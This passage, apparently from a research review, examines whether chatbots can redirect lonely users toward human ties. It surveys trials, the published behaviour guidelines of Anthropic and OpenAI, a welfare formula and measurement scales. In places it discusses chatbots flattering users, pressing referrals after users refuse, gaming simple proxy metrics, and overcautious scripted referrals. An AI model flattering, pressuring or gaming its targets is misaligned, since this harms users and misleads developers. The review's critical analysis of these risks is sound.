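2. They placed each one on a set of concentric circles, with the most important nearest the centre, and checked the finished map with the facilitator.
3. They answered questions about the activities they enjoyed and the support they needed.
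4. The tool matched their answers to a database of local groups and showed the nearby ones on a street map.

People received a copy of their network map and details of the activities they preferred. After three months they could repeat the process. The comparison group got their organisation's usual help.

A chatbot could run most of this in conversation. If the man put his sister in the innermost circle and three footballers in the next, the resulting picture of his life would be hard to reconcile with "nobody", and the chatbot would have a better idea of whom to ask about.

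Six months later, though, the tool had made no meaningful difference. The intervention group scored 0.21 points higher than the comparison group on a mental health questionnaire, and the researchers had defined a meaningful difference as 4 points. The plausible range, from −1.74 to 2.16, excludes a benefit of that size. Band and colleagues also found little or no effect on loneliness or social isolation. Among those who reported their activities, both groups started with an average of about 2.3 activities, which rose slightly by three months but showed no increase by six. The tool seems to have failed because it got hardly anyone to join a club, rather than because clubs do nothing for lonely people.

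The pandemic is an obvious explanation. Recruitment stopped for eight months in 2020. Roughly a third of the participants had finished by then, another third had joined before the pandemic and answered their follow-up questions during the first lockdown, and the rest joined after recruitment resumed, under changing restrictions. A list of nearby groups is not much use when the groups aren't meeting. Band and colleagues analysed the whole period together, assuming the pandemic would leave the difference between the trial groups largely unchanged. That seems optimistic for a tool meant mainly to get people out of the house. About a quarter of the six-month questionnaires were also missing.

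The researchers say Covid was only part of the problem. They say people liked the tool and were willing to go to groups, but often found that there were few nearby, or that they couldn't get to them or afford them. Some wanted help with their confidence first. Band and colleagues now recommend combining psychological help with practical help, such as free transport, and putting more resources into local groups.

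Interviews with 20 of the participants, reported in *Understanding the Meaning of Loneliness and Social Engagement* (Band and Rogers, 2024), help explain these obstacles. One person couldn't afford to heat their home and thought that paying for taxis to a group would be "a little bit over the top". A man without a partner expected to be judged if he turned up alone at events full of families. Another participant wanted "a buddy" who would get to know them over a few sessions and then go with them to a group. Many of those interviewed felt lonely despite having people around them, so a list of clubs didn't address their problem.

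One participant now went out to photograph kingfishers with a neighbour they had met through a friend. The friend had made the introduction, which was the hardest part and which PALS left to the participants.

A chatbot could do some things that PALS didn't. It could look up the last bus, find a free group, and ask every week how it went, whereas PALS offered two sessions in six months. It could also let the man practise walking into a room of strangers and introducing himself. But it couldn't go with him, and it would have the same short list of local groups to choose from.

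### Asking people to take small steps

Perhaps joining a group is too big a step. Nod, the app for first-year students mentioned earlier, sets much smaller challenges, such as getting someone a snack from the dining hall or asking a couple more questions when you want to leave a conversation. Afterwards the student rates how it went, and the app offers an exercise, such as savouring a good experience or being kinder to oneself about a bad one.

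Bruehlman-Senecal, Hook and colleagues (2020), in *Smartphone App to Address Loneliness Among College Students*, gave 100 students the app at once and had 121 others wait four weeks. They recruited so that about half the sample was lonely. On a loneliness scale from 8 to 32, the average fell from 18.9 to 16.7 among students with the app and from 18.9 to 16.9 among those without it.

The most likely reason is that students did hardly any of Nod's challenges. The median number completed in four weeks was zero. Some students may have done challenges without recording them, since 41% said they had used what they learned from Nod in their daily lives. By contrast, participants in the trial by Guingrich and Graziano spent their ten minutes chatting with the chatbot Replika or playing word games on an average of 6.6 days a week. They had a set daily task, whereas Nod's users could ignore the app.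 But a support chatbot's users could ignore its suggestions too.

Nod may have helped the students who most needed it. Among those who began with more symptoms of depression, students with the app ended up less lonely than similar students without it. Lonelier students with the app also reported more support and a stronger sense of belonging than similar students still waiting for it. The researchers had predicted that vulnerable students would benefit more, which makes the result more credible. But these students barely used the app, so it is odd that it would have helped them. Just reading other students' accounts in the app of how long friendships take to form may have reassured them.

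Within the app group, students who completed more challenges tended to have a larger drop in loneliness, though the correlation was modest (0.23). This could mean that the challenges worked, or that they were easier for students who were already making friends.

Results for other programmes are not much stronger. Vazquez Alvarez and colleagues reviewed six programmes meant to improve young adults' social connections, including Nod. Across the three they could pool, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and depression fell by a statistically significant 0.19.

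A more specific request may work better than a menu of challenges. *Digital bridges to social connection* (Hansen, Johansen and colleagues, 2025), a review of digital programmes against loneliness, includes a trial with 912 US students. Some were asked to express gratitude, either by texting their thanks to people who had helped them or by sharing it on social media, while others recorded their daily activities. After a week, the students who had expressed gratitude felt more connected to people.

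This is fairly close to a chatbot helping the man write to his sister. Thanking her for something specific might be an easier way to resume contact than explaining months of silence. But the students were completing a task for a study, and the finding is about how connected they felt. It doesn't show that anyone had a longer conversation as a result or was still in touch a month later.

### A chatbot that carries news between relatives

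Researchers in Japan tested a chatbot that talks separately to a grandparent and a grandchild, then tells each of them a little about the other (Mitsuno, Ban and colleagues, 2026, *Dialogue Agents that Share Family Information to Strengthen Grandparent–Grandchild Relationships*). The trial lasted ten days and included 52 pairs who lived apart. The grandparents were 77 on average and the grandchildren 22.

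The chatbot messaged each person around five times a day on the messaging app LINE, with questions such as what they had eaten for lunch. When one grandparent said they were at home cleaning the shoe rack, the chatbot replied that it had heard the grandchild was at home the other day too. People using the version that shared news received about twelve such updates over the ten days, and they knew that the chatbot might pass on what they told it. Half the pairs used a version that asked the same questions but shared nothing.

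Afterwards, people said in their own words whether their connection with the other person had changed. Twenty coders sorted the answers without knowing which version each person had used.

| Reported a closer connection | Chatbot that shared news | Chatbot that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparents | 14 of 26 | 4 of 26 |
| Grandchildren | 16 of 26 | 6 of 26 |

However, the two versions did not differ significantly on a standard scale of closeness. That analysis left out 23 grandparents who had failed an attention check, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The written answers may also be less reliable, because people who know that a chatbot has been passing on family news can easily guess what answer is expected when researchers ask about their family connection. Anxiety fell with both versions, and sharing news made no significant difference.

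Mitsuno and colleagues didn't report whether the pairs phoned or visited each other more. One grandparent wrote that the chatbot "made me want to see them", which is encouraging. But a grandmother who hears from the chatbot every day what her grandson had for lunch could also feel less need to ring him. Hearing that he has exams next week might prompt her to call, but she might not call afterwards if the chatbot has already told her how they went.

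Like Remini, the chatbot that helps pairs reminisce, the chatbot for grandparents and grandchildren talks with both people. It also gives them something to talk about without telling either one to get in touch. However, both must agree to let it pass on parts of their private conversations. Grandparents and grandchildren who sign up for a study together are also presumably on good terms already.

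### A chatbot that encourages contact in real life

Flourish, a well-being app for students, is closer to what most defenders of bridging have in mind. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel, discusses it with them, and recommends an activity. Some activities are solitary, such as journaling or breathing exercises, while others involve people, such as complimenting someone or having a meaningful conversation. When a user has good news, Sunnie may encourage them to share it with someone. The app's designers say they want it to encourage connections with other people "rather than only with AI".

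Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US colleges either to use the Flourish app at least two days a week for six weeks or to wait. Both groups became less lonely over the term, but students with the app did so faster, and their sense of belonging on campus grew relative to the waiting group's. Both differences were statistically significant but very small, with standardised coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness and 0.04 for belonging. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

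The researchers suspect that the social activities account for part of the improvement, but they didn't measure how much time students spent with other people, so the improvement could equally have come from talking to Sunnie. In written comments at the end, 22% of students credited the chatbot with helping them and 8% credited the activities. Students may also have answered more cheerfully simply because they had a new app while others were still waiting for it.

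The researchers' ties to the company that makes Flourish are another reason for caution. Two of the six work for the company and sit on its board. A third, De Freitas, whose experiments with companion chatbots were described earlier, advises the company and owns shares in it.

The Sunnie trial comes closest to testing a chatbot that redirects people while supporting them. It offers some evidence that students will tolerate such suggestions, since about three-quarters were still opening the app at least occasionally in the trial's last two weeks. But it tested all of the app's features together. To find out what the social suggestions add, researchers would have to compare Sunnie with a version that never mentions other people.

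### Rehearsing with simulated people

Some people know whom they want to talk to but are too frightened to do it. The usual treatment is exposure therapy, in which a person faces feared situations step by step until the fear becomes manageable. *VChatter* (Zhang, Tsang and Peng, 2024) describes a system that imitates this with several chatbots. One plays a therapist, who asks what the user is afraid of and draws up a plan. Others play the people in increasingly difficult scenes, and they speak aloud to make the scenes more realistic. A user might start by chatting to one friendly colleague and work up to telling a story to the whole lunch table.

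In a six-day study with ten users, VChatter appeared to reduce social anxiety, feelings of isolation and avoidance of other people. The study was too small and too short to show much more than that the approach is feasible. People often feel less anxious after several days of attention to a problem, whatever form the attention takes.

A survey that researchers ran before building VChatter suggests that the people who most need help are difficult to reach. They asked 36 people with social anxiety to rate how useful a conversational agent would be on a seven-point scale. Ratings averaged 6.33 among those with milder anxiety and 4.74 among those whose anxiety scores suggested a clinical disorder. Six people, all in the more anxious group, had little or no interest in using one and said they didn't want to take part in any kind of social interaction.

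Those who liked the idea wanted the agent to be outgoing, gentle, patient and willing to listen, and Zhang, Tsang and Peng designed the simulated people to be friendly. Their friendliness makes it easier to start, but the man's colleagues will sometimes be bored or in a hurry. If he practises only with people who find him interesting, he may learn to feel safe with chatbots but not at lunch with colleagues, and he could even come to prefer the practice. The simulated people would therefore need to become less accommodating over time, perhaps by looking at a phone while he tells a story, and the plan would need to end with a real lunch.

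### Asking for advice and writing the message oneself

Many people already use general-purpose chatbots to work out how to deal with someone they know. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30 who did this. The participants asked the AI for a strategy, such as whether to apologise after an argument, and then decided for themselves what to say. This avoids much of the trouble with AI-written messages, because the other person receives the user's own words.

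Participants said the advice calmed them down, kept arguments from escalating and helped them see the other person's side. Wan and Hwang also describe a "self-limiting dynamic", in which people who learn to communicate better may gradually rely on AI less. This is the best sign so far that the fading of support could happen with relationships as well as with wooden blocks. However, only the advice fades, and the user still needs a relationship in which to use it.

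The evidence is thin. The researchers sought people who had asked AI for this kind of advice, which left out anyone who found the idea unappealing. They also relied on participants' impressions of needing AI less rather than records of use. Participants disagreed about the long-term effects. Some thought their relationships had improved, while others found the advice useful mainly for getting through a particular conversation.

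Some users' reasons for asking an AI for help are a bit worrying for efforts to steer them toward other people. One man said he felt embarrassed asking people for help, as if he owed them a favour, but didn't feel that way with AI. Yet owing each other small favours is part of how friendships work. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make up with his girlfriend may get on better with her but have one less conversation with the friend he would otherwise have asked. A study would have to measure both relationships to tell whether the chatbot had helped.

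Several participants also preferred AI because they thought friends always take your side while the AI was neutral. The research on flattery gives reason to doubt the AI's neutrality, especially when the subject is a relationship.

### How digital programmes compare

Hansen and colleagues' review of 40 randomised trials from 2022 onwards, with 6,062 participants, helps put these results in proportion. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much loneliness fell compared with control groups.

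| Kind of programme | Trials | Fall in loneliness | Range of plausible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological, with other people involved | 6 | 0.34 | 0.15 to 0.52 |
| Psychological, alone and self-guided | 13 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.31 |
| Social support or contact | 3 | 0.20 | −0.40 to 0.80 |
| Conversational robots and chatbots | 2 | 0.08 | −0.48 to 0.64 |
| Robot pets | 2 | 1.17 | 0.11 to 2.24 |

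Programmes designed to provide support or contact had no clear effect on loneliness or social isolation. But there were only three: an online platform for people caring for someone with dementia, phone calls from volunteers, and a programme to help families communicate across generations. The range of plausible effects includes both a large benefit and considerable harm, so these results don't show that digital contact is ineffective.

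Psychological programmes did somewhat better when they involved other people, and group formats also did better in the wider research on teaching coping skills. This is a reason for designers to have a chatbot bring a few users together for an exercise instead of coaching each of them alone.

Robot pets reduced loneliness by far the most, although this result rests on two small trials. In one of them, dialysis patients spent twenty minutes with a robot cat during treatment. A robot cat may provide company, but it doesn't add anyone to a patient's personal network. A large fall in loneliness therefore can't prove that a programme has strengthened human ties, and neither can the small fall with Flourish.

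One of the few trials to reduce social isolation did so by having lonely people help others. Researchers in Hong Kong recruited 375 people aged 50 to 70 who reported being lonely, and trained some of them to support their peers by telephone twice a week for six months. If the result holds up, a chatbot might do well to suggest people a lonely user could help, perhaps by volunteering on a helpline, as well as people who could help the user.

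Hansen and colleagues judged only two of the 40 trials to have a low risk of bias, and none of the trials followed people for more than four months after the programme ended. They recommend using digital tools to direct people to offline programmes, which is a form of redirecting, but as an idea to develop rather than something the trials have shown to work.

### From helpful contact to a helpful chatbot

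The student texting trial is weak support for a chatbot that suggests messaging a friend, because the researchers found the friend, arranged a meeting and told both students to write every day. A chatbot that only suggests sending a message leaves the user to do all of this, so the better comparison is Nod, whose typical user didn't complete a single challenge. The trial by Zhao and colleagues also offers little support. It found that people saw slightly more of others when they went without AI, and a chatbot can't produce that effect by encouraging people to talk to it about their friends.

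There is decent evidence that contact with people can reduce loneliness, but hardly any that a chatbot can bring about that contact. Flourish and the Japanese chatbot might have done so, but nobody counted how often their users called or visited other people.

Chatbots could be better at this than the tools researchers have tried. When Bruehlman-Senecal and colleagues asked students how to improve Nod, most wanted it to be more personal, and chatbots are good at personalizing what they say. Instead of telling the man to buy someone a snack, a chatbot could remember that one of the footballers also has a sick father, and ask on Wednesday whether the two of them had talked. That might be enough to get him to start the conversation if he holds back because he doesn't know how to begin.

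Encouragement probably won't be enough if he holds back because he expects his sister not to answer, or because he finishes work after she has gone to bed. A set time to talk may help him more. The chatbot could help him propose a regular call on Sunday afternoons, which, if his sister agreed, would give them something like the routine the students had.

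## How the goal could be written down

A developer who wants a chatbot to help the man set up a Sunday call without nagging him has to express that goal in a form that can guide training and testing. So far companies have mostly used prose. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document about how their models should behave, and both have written about the user's other relationships.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

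*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, sets out the values that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic published it in January 2026 and uses it in training. Its test for reliance on Claude is whether the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may be happy never to learn how to write it. According to the document, Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares whether the person has "other beneficial sources of support".

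They also consider fostering isolation corrosive, along with flattery and manipulation, and encouraging genuine connection a sign of real care. But they call paternalism and moralising disrespectful. Claude could fall short of this by never asking about the sister or by asking about her every night.

Askell and colleagues leave the frequency open on purpose, because they generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. One of their examples of a bad rule is "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". They fear that if Claude learned to follow that rule even when it didn't help the person, it might learn more generally to put covering itself ahead of the person's needs. Anna probably encountered this behaviour when she had to argue with a chatbot to get any sympathy.

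OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it had made some of the Spec's goals more explicit, including that the model should "support and respect users' real-world relationships". It also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI defines emotional reliance as an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life.

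OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which the company reorganised the Spec in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines one of them, human agency, as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage that applies to the case of the sister. The model may point out that a user could later regret an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision already made. By that standard, ChatGPT could ask the man whether he would be glad, a year from now, to have rung her, but it couldn't proceed as though he had said yes.

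Mowshowitz sees the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character. He also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. The man's case is difficult because he would rather not bother his sister and says the chatbot is helping. Neither "support and respect" nor "other beneficial sources of support" specifies whether a model should bring her up again next week.

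A well-worded goal also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In OpenAI's tests of how well models comply with the Spec as a whole, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts cut replies that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. Because this figure covers only the model's replies, it doesn't show whether any users contacted a friend. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* reports on flattery and on conversations about suicide and self-harm, which are easier to check than whether Claude's users have other support.

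New York and California instead require reminders that a chatbot isn't human, but these reminders don't encourage users to see other people. It is unclear whether any law in force requires such encouragement. Such a law would be awkward to enforce, because checking a transcript for a sentence about friends is much easier than finding out whether the user has friends.

### What would count as an improvement

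A more exact version of the goal has to define what makes a personal network better. A sensible definition is that the man gets more of the support he wants from people, has some chance to give it, and hasn't lost a tie he wanted to keep. The number of ties is a poor measure, because if he drifts away from two footballers he never much liked and starts talking to his sister every Sunday, he has a better network with fewer ties.

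This definition depends on what the user wants, so a chatbot would have nothing to improve for the retired woman who is content with two regular contacts. It could also set too low a standard for a chatbot, because some lonely people have stopped hoping for company. But a developer who overrules people about what they want faces the autonomy argument.

The timing of measurement also matters, because friendships form slowly. A developer could check after eight weeks that nobody is worse off, and judge success after six months or a year.

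Progress should be measured against what would have happened otherwise, because a man who moved to a new city in the spring will probably know more people by autumn whatever his chatbot does.

### A formula for the user's welfare

One simple way to put these pieces together is to add up a user's welfare over $T$ weeks:

$$W=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f(p_t+\lambda c_t)+\mu g_t\right]$$

- $p_t$ is the support the user gets from people in week $t$.
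- $c_t$ is the support the user gets from the chatbot that week.
- $\lambda$ (lambda) is how much a unit of chatbot support is worth compared with a unit from a person.
- $f$ turns support into welfare. It rises steeply for someone with little support and goes flat once they have as much as they want.
- $g_t$ is the support the user gives to others, and $\mu$ (mu) is how much giving it is worth to the user.

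The chatbot's contribution is $W$ with the chatbot minus $W$ without it. Displacement doesn't need a separate term, because if chatting replaces phone calls, a high $c$ this month leads to a lower $p$ next month, and the sum falls.

Much of the disagreement between the four views is about these terms. People who think chatbot support is good in itself put $\lambda$ close to 1, while defenders of bridging think $\lambda$ is lower and $\mu$ is substantial. Teaching coping skills changes $f$, since someone who copes well needs less support. Equipping volunteers raises $p$ directly.

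Some invented numbers show how much depends on $\lambda$. Let $f$ be the square root, and leave out the support he gives. At first the man gets 1 unit of support a week from people. A chatbot that only keeps him company adds 4 units. A bridging chatbot adds 3, because it spends part of each conversation on awkward questions about his sister. After eight weeks, these questions have led to people giving him 3 units a week, and he needs only 1 from the chatbot.

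| Welfare per week | Weeks 1 to 8 | From week 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Company only, $\lambda=0.5$ | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Bridging, $\lambda=0.5$ | 1.58 | 1.87 |
| Company only, $\lambda=1$ | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Bridging, $\lambda=1$ | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If chatbot support is worth half as much as human support, bridging is behind for the first eight weeks and makes up the loss in week 17. If the two are worth the same, bridging never catches up, and only the value of giving support could justify it.

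Bridging also has to work often enough. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the chatbot returns to plain company after eight weeks if nobody has answered the user. Bridging then has to succeed for about 48% of users to break even over six months, but for only about 20% over a year. The inputs are invented, so the percentages mean little, but a low success rate can make bridging not worthwhile over a few months and matter much less over a year.

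Nobody knows the real value of $\lambda$, and it surely varies from person to person. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the people who clearly preferred an AI's support were the ones who had chosen an AI. It probably also varies with the kind of support, and is higher for advice about a lease than for sympathy about a dying father.

### Limits that the sum should not override

A chatbot that only maximised $W$ might pester the man for eight weeks because it forecast a high $W$. A developer can prevent this with a few limits that apply regardless of the forecast.

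The chatbot should get the user's consent. It could ask him early on whether he would like it to bring up the people in his life, explain why, and let him change his mind at any time. Hiding the aim would fit badly with the honesty standard Askell and colleagues set for Claude, which is that it should basically never deceive the people it talks to.

The chatbot also shouldn't pressure the user. It should be just as warm to him whether or not he has rung his sister. If he turns down a suggestion, the chatbot may ask what makes it hard, but it shouldn't repeat the suggestion that night.

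The chatbot should also never withdraw help in a crisis. Anthropic's protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm includes measures to connect users with crisis support. This limit would also require the chatbot to keep talking to the user after giving him a crisis line number. Askell and colleagues accept that firm rules make sense where mistakes are very costly, as they are here. When to mention his sister in ordinary conversations is better left to judgment.

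### A rule for doing less

Fading doesn't have to mean refusing to talk. The chatbot can answer whenever the man writes and cut back only on what it starts itself. It might have three levels:

- Level 3: it checks in most days, helps him plan contact with people and asks how it went.
- Level 2: it stops checking in, but still asks about people when he writes.
- Level 1: it helps with whatever he brings and leaves the rest to him.

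If he agrees, the level drops by one after two weeks in a row in which someone gave him support he found useful and his distress got no worse. It returns to level 3 at once if he asks for more help, sounds more distressed, or loses touch or falls out with someone he was relying on.

The rule makes the chatbot slow to step away and quick to step back in, because stepping away too soon is the worse mistake. It may leave the user with nobody, whereas stepping back in too soon only means a few unnecessary questions.

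Under the rule, sending his sister a message doesn't count as success, because she may not answer. Using the app less doesn't count either, because he may be withdrawing from everyone.

Chatbots will miss some of the signs that should make them return to the subject. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) tested how well language models detect signs of risk in people's relationships with AI companions. For one sign, emotional distress after a conflict, a combination of three models found about half the cases and raised no false alarms when it had no examples to learn from. With examples, it found two-thirds at best, and one alarm in seven was false. These figures are rough because there were probably only nine cases. Still, a chatbot should ask the man whether he is fine rather than assume so because it has detected nothing.

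He should also know from the start that the check-ins will taper off. Poonsiriwong and colleagues show that abrupt changes can hurt users. After the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, users described their companions as "cold" and "lobotomized". When another app, Soulmate, shut down later that year, its users held digital funerals. The built-in ending that Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose would avoid that surprise, but a fixed date wouldn't depend on whether the sister has written back.

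### Eight weeks with one user

Here is how the rule might work for the man, in an invented case. He has agreed that the chatbot may ask about people.

| Week | What happens | Level at the end of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He writes on four nights. The chatbot keeps him company and asks whom he misses. | 3 |
| 2 | He texts his sister and hears nothing. The chatbot stays with his disappointment and doesn't suggest a second text that night. | 3 |
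| 3 | She replies that her divorce has swallowed the month. They talk on Sunday, and it helps. | 3 |
| 4 | They talk again, and he tells her he is frightened about their father. He agrees to drop the check-ins. | 2 |
| 5 | A third call. He writes to the chatbot once, about a work problem. | 2 |
| 6 | Their father goes into hospital. She is angry that he hasn't visited, and he writes on three nights, very upset. | 3 |
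| 7 | He visits, and they make up. She rings him on Thursday to talk about her lawyer. | 3 |
| 8 | Another good call. He says he can manage without the check-ins. | 2 |

A fixed eight-week programme would have been winding down in week 6, when he needed it most. The rule leaves him at level 2 after two months, but he now has a weekly call, and his sister has started to rely on him too. This may still look like slow progress to a developer who hoped he would have left by then.

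The outcome can't be attributed entirely to the chatbot, because she might have rung about the hospital anyway, and that call might have restarted their relationship. If he had got tired of the chatbot's questions in week 5 and said the calls were going well when they weren't, the rule would have moved him down a level just before the bad week.

### How simple targets go wrong

A welfare formula is hard to train on because most of its terms describe events outside the conversation, so developers will be tempted to reward something they can count.

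Developers could count how often the chatbot mentions friends. In a hypothetical example, policy A mentions friends in every conversation, and 10 of its 100 users contact someone. Policy B mentions them in 40% of conversations, and 25 of its 100 users contact someone. Training that rewards mentions would favor A, even though more of B's users contact someone. Perhaps A's users have learned to skip the line about friends, while B waits to mention friends until the user has just named someone.

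Suppose also that 12 of 100 similar users contact someone when the chatbot never raises the subject. B has then led 13 more people to contact someone, and A may have discouraged two, though a difference of two could easily be chance. Someone who saw only A's own figures would think it had helped ten people.

Rewarding contact itself would be better, and B would win. But a message to an ex at two in the morning, or a message that nobody answered, would count as much as a call to a sister.

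Counting referrals rewards a chatbot for persisting when users refuse. By that measure, the chatbot that paid the least attention to refusals in the audit by Nepal and colleagues would have scored best. A referral to a service with a six-month waiting list would also count as much as one to a service with no wait.

The easiest way for a chatbot to shorten conversations is to be dull or cold, which makes shorter sessions a risky target even if the worry is that people spend too long with chatbots. The man would close the app at twenty to two and lie awake, or open a different one. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company intends not to optimise for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" is a sensible qualifier, since forty minutes spent working out what to tell his sister could be good for the man. But the length of a session doesn't show whether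 it was beneficial, so someone has to decide that.

User ratings have the opposite fault, because they would favour flattery, which most people preferred in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues. A man who is angry with his sister may highly rate a chatbot that agrees she is selfish, before he has seen how the advice affects their next phone call. Asking him a month later whether he was glad of the advice would come closer to Anthropic's test of what people endorse on reflection.

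Combining the four targets wouldn't solve the problem. The chatbot could reply, "You're right, she has treated you badly. Have you talked to a friend or a counsellor? Take care!" This mentions a friend, makes a referral, ends the conversation quickly and will probably please him, but it also leaves him a little further from his sister.

### Something to maximise, or a limit

A developer who has a decent measure of a user's ties to other people still has to decide how to use it. One option is to train the chatbot to strengthen those ties as much as possible. The other is to let it pursue the user's welfare however it can, as long as it doesn't leave those ties weaker than they would have been without the chatbot.

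Maximising has the advantage of being ambitious, because it gives the chatbot a reason to remember that one of the footballers also has a sick father. But it also rewards the chatbot for exploiting any flaw in the measure, and the flaw matters more as training is intensified. If the measure keeps rising with every new contact, the chatbot can never fully meet its goal, even with the retired woman.

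People who hold the other views can accept the limit more easily. Under it, a chatbot could keep the man company all night or teach him to question his thoughts, as long as his friendships don't suffer. But it could not side with him against his sister every evening if that turned out to drive them apart.

The limit does least for the people bridging is most meant to help, because someone with no ties has none to weaken. A chatbot could keep that person company for ten years without breaking the limit. A developer could also run a trial as small as the Replika one by Guingrich and Graziano, find no significant harm, and declare the limit met, even though a small trial can miss harm. And a limit on the average allows a chatbot to strengthen ties for seventy users while weakening them for thirty, so a developer would have to check separately on groups such as people who start with few friends.

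A chatbot could combine the two options by applying the limit to everyone and actively pursuing stronger ties only for users who say they want that. OpenAI's phrase already allows both, since respecting a relationship is close to a limit and supporting it is closer to a goal. Some of the loneliest users will never ask for help with their relationships, which is a good reason to let the chatbot offer it once.

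## How to measure whether a user's human ties grew

A developer has to find out what happened to users' human ties, whether the aim is to strengthen them or just to avoid damaging them. There are three levels of evidence: what the chatbot said, what the user did next, and what the user's personal network looked like months later. Developers already have the chatbot's replies in their logs, but the goal of redirecting users toward human relationships is to change their personal networks, which are much harder to observe.

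### From a suggestion to a lasting tie

Suppose a bridging chatbot suggests to each of its 1,000 users that they contact someone. 300 users send a message, and 180 get an answer. Six months later, 60 are in regular touch with someone they weren't talking to before.

If we looked only at the logs, the chatbot would seem to have succeeded with everyone. Counting messages gives 300 successes, and counting answers gives 180. Even counting only the 60 users who ended up in touch with someone new overstates the effect, because people make friends and make up with relatives without help. If 50 of 1,000 similar users of an ordinary chatbot also ended up in touch with someone new, the bridging chatbot accounts for about ten of the 60.

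Each step can fail for a different reason. The user may ignore the suggestion, as most of Nod's users seem to have ignored its challenges. The other person may answer once and then not keep in touch. A new tie can also weaken an old one, for instance if the man rings his sister on the evenings when he used to play football. And a developer who counted only suggestions and the calls that followed them would miss any ties that improved because of the chatbot's other replies.

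### Measuring loneliness

Researchers most often use the UCLA Loneliness Scale. *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys* (Hughes, Waite and colleagues, 2004) reprints a version with 20 statements, such as "There is no one I can turn to" and "People are around me but not with me". People rate each statement from "never" (1) to "often" (4). Researchers reverse the scores for positive statements, such as "There are people I feel close to", then add up all the scores for a total between 20 and 80.

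Hughes and colleagues also made a short version for telephone surveys. Its three questions cover how often people lack companionship, feel left out, and feel isolated from others, and totals run from 3 to 9. The short and long scores correlated at 0.82, but this overstates their agreement because the long version's twenty questions include the same three. In *Measuring loneliness* (2024), Gosling, Colle and colleagues gave both scales to 1,742 French midwifery students and found a correlation of 0.68.

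Gosling and colleagues found that the two scales worked about equally well when used as scores, but often classified different students as lonely. The share of students counted as lonely also varied greatly with the cutoff. A developer who reports that fewer users are lonely might therefore have got a different result with another cutoff, so average scores are safer to report.

The larger problem is that the scale measures a feeling. Hughes and colleagues compared the loneliness of 2,182 mostly older Americans with signs of isolation, including whether they were married, whom they lived with and whether they volunteered. Every sign was linked to loneliness, but none explained more than 5% of the variation in loneliness. The survey didn't directly measure how often people saw their friends, which might have explained more.

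A companion chatbot could also change people's questionnaire answers without changing their human relationships. Someone who talks to Replika every night could truthfully say that he never lacks companionship. A statement such as "There are people I can talk to" is harder to agree with for someone who has only a chatbot to talk to. Researchers could compare answers to the two kinds of statement, and if only those about companionship improve, the chatbot is probably providing the company.

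Successful bridging might make someone lonelier for a while. If the man starts hoping for more from his sister, the gap between the relationships he has and those he wants widens until she responds. A developer who measured only loneliness after four weeks might abandon a chatbot that was about to help him.

Loneliness and contact with other people can also fall together. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that both fell slightly in the 28-day ChatGPT experiment described earlier. If the researchers had measured only loneliness, the results would have looked like a small success.

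### What researchers have measured so far

Studies of older adults often leave open whether participants' human ties grew. *AI-Based Social Connection Interventions of Emerging Categories of Support for Older Adults* (Kim, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 studies published from 2016 to 2025. About half tested companion robots, and only five tested chatbots. Loneliness was the most commonly measured outcome. Twelve studies reported that people felt less lonely or isolated, while eight found no significant change or mixed results.

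Some studies also measured interaction, but the review's category for this includes talking to the AI as well as to relatives, carers and other older people. If a woman in a care home starts chatting with a robot for an hour a day, her interaction goes up even if she says nothing to the other residents. Some studies found that the technology got people talking to one another. But in the 14 studies of products that offered company without help with daily routines, Kim, Ren and colleagues found limited evidence of longer-term changes such as taking part in more social activities.

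Few of the studies could show what caused a change. Ten compared groups, and five had more than 100 participants. About a third lasted less than four weeks, though benefits can fade later. In a South Korean study of a companion robot, depression had improved at three months, but the improvement was gone by six.

*Digital interventions for subjective and objective social isolation among individuals* reviews 32 studies of programmes for people with mental health conditions. Of these, 29 measured only how isolated people felt, two measured only objective isolation, such as network size or time spent with others, and one measured both. Even the planned trial of a "Kind Challenge" on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, has loneliness as its main outcome and social isolation as a secondary one, according to *A randomised controlled trial of the Nextdoor Kind Challenge*.

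People who think chatbot support is good in itself may not object to this, since they mainly want people to feel less alone. But there is little evidence from older adults on whether it does make them feel less alone. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) found eight randomised trials, only three of which measured loneliness. Their combined results were compatible with anything from a very large fall in loneliness to a large rise.

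### Counting the people in someone's life

The Lubben Social Network Scale asks about numbers of people. PhenX Toolkit's *Social Support* (2016) reprints the six-question version. Three questions ask how many relatives a person sees or hears from at least once a month, can talk to about private matters, and could call on for help. The other three ask the same about friends. Each answer scores from 0 to 5:

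| Number of people | None | One | Two | Three or four | Five to eight | Nine or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
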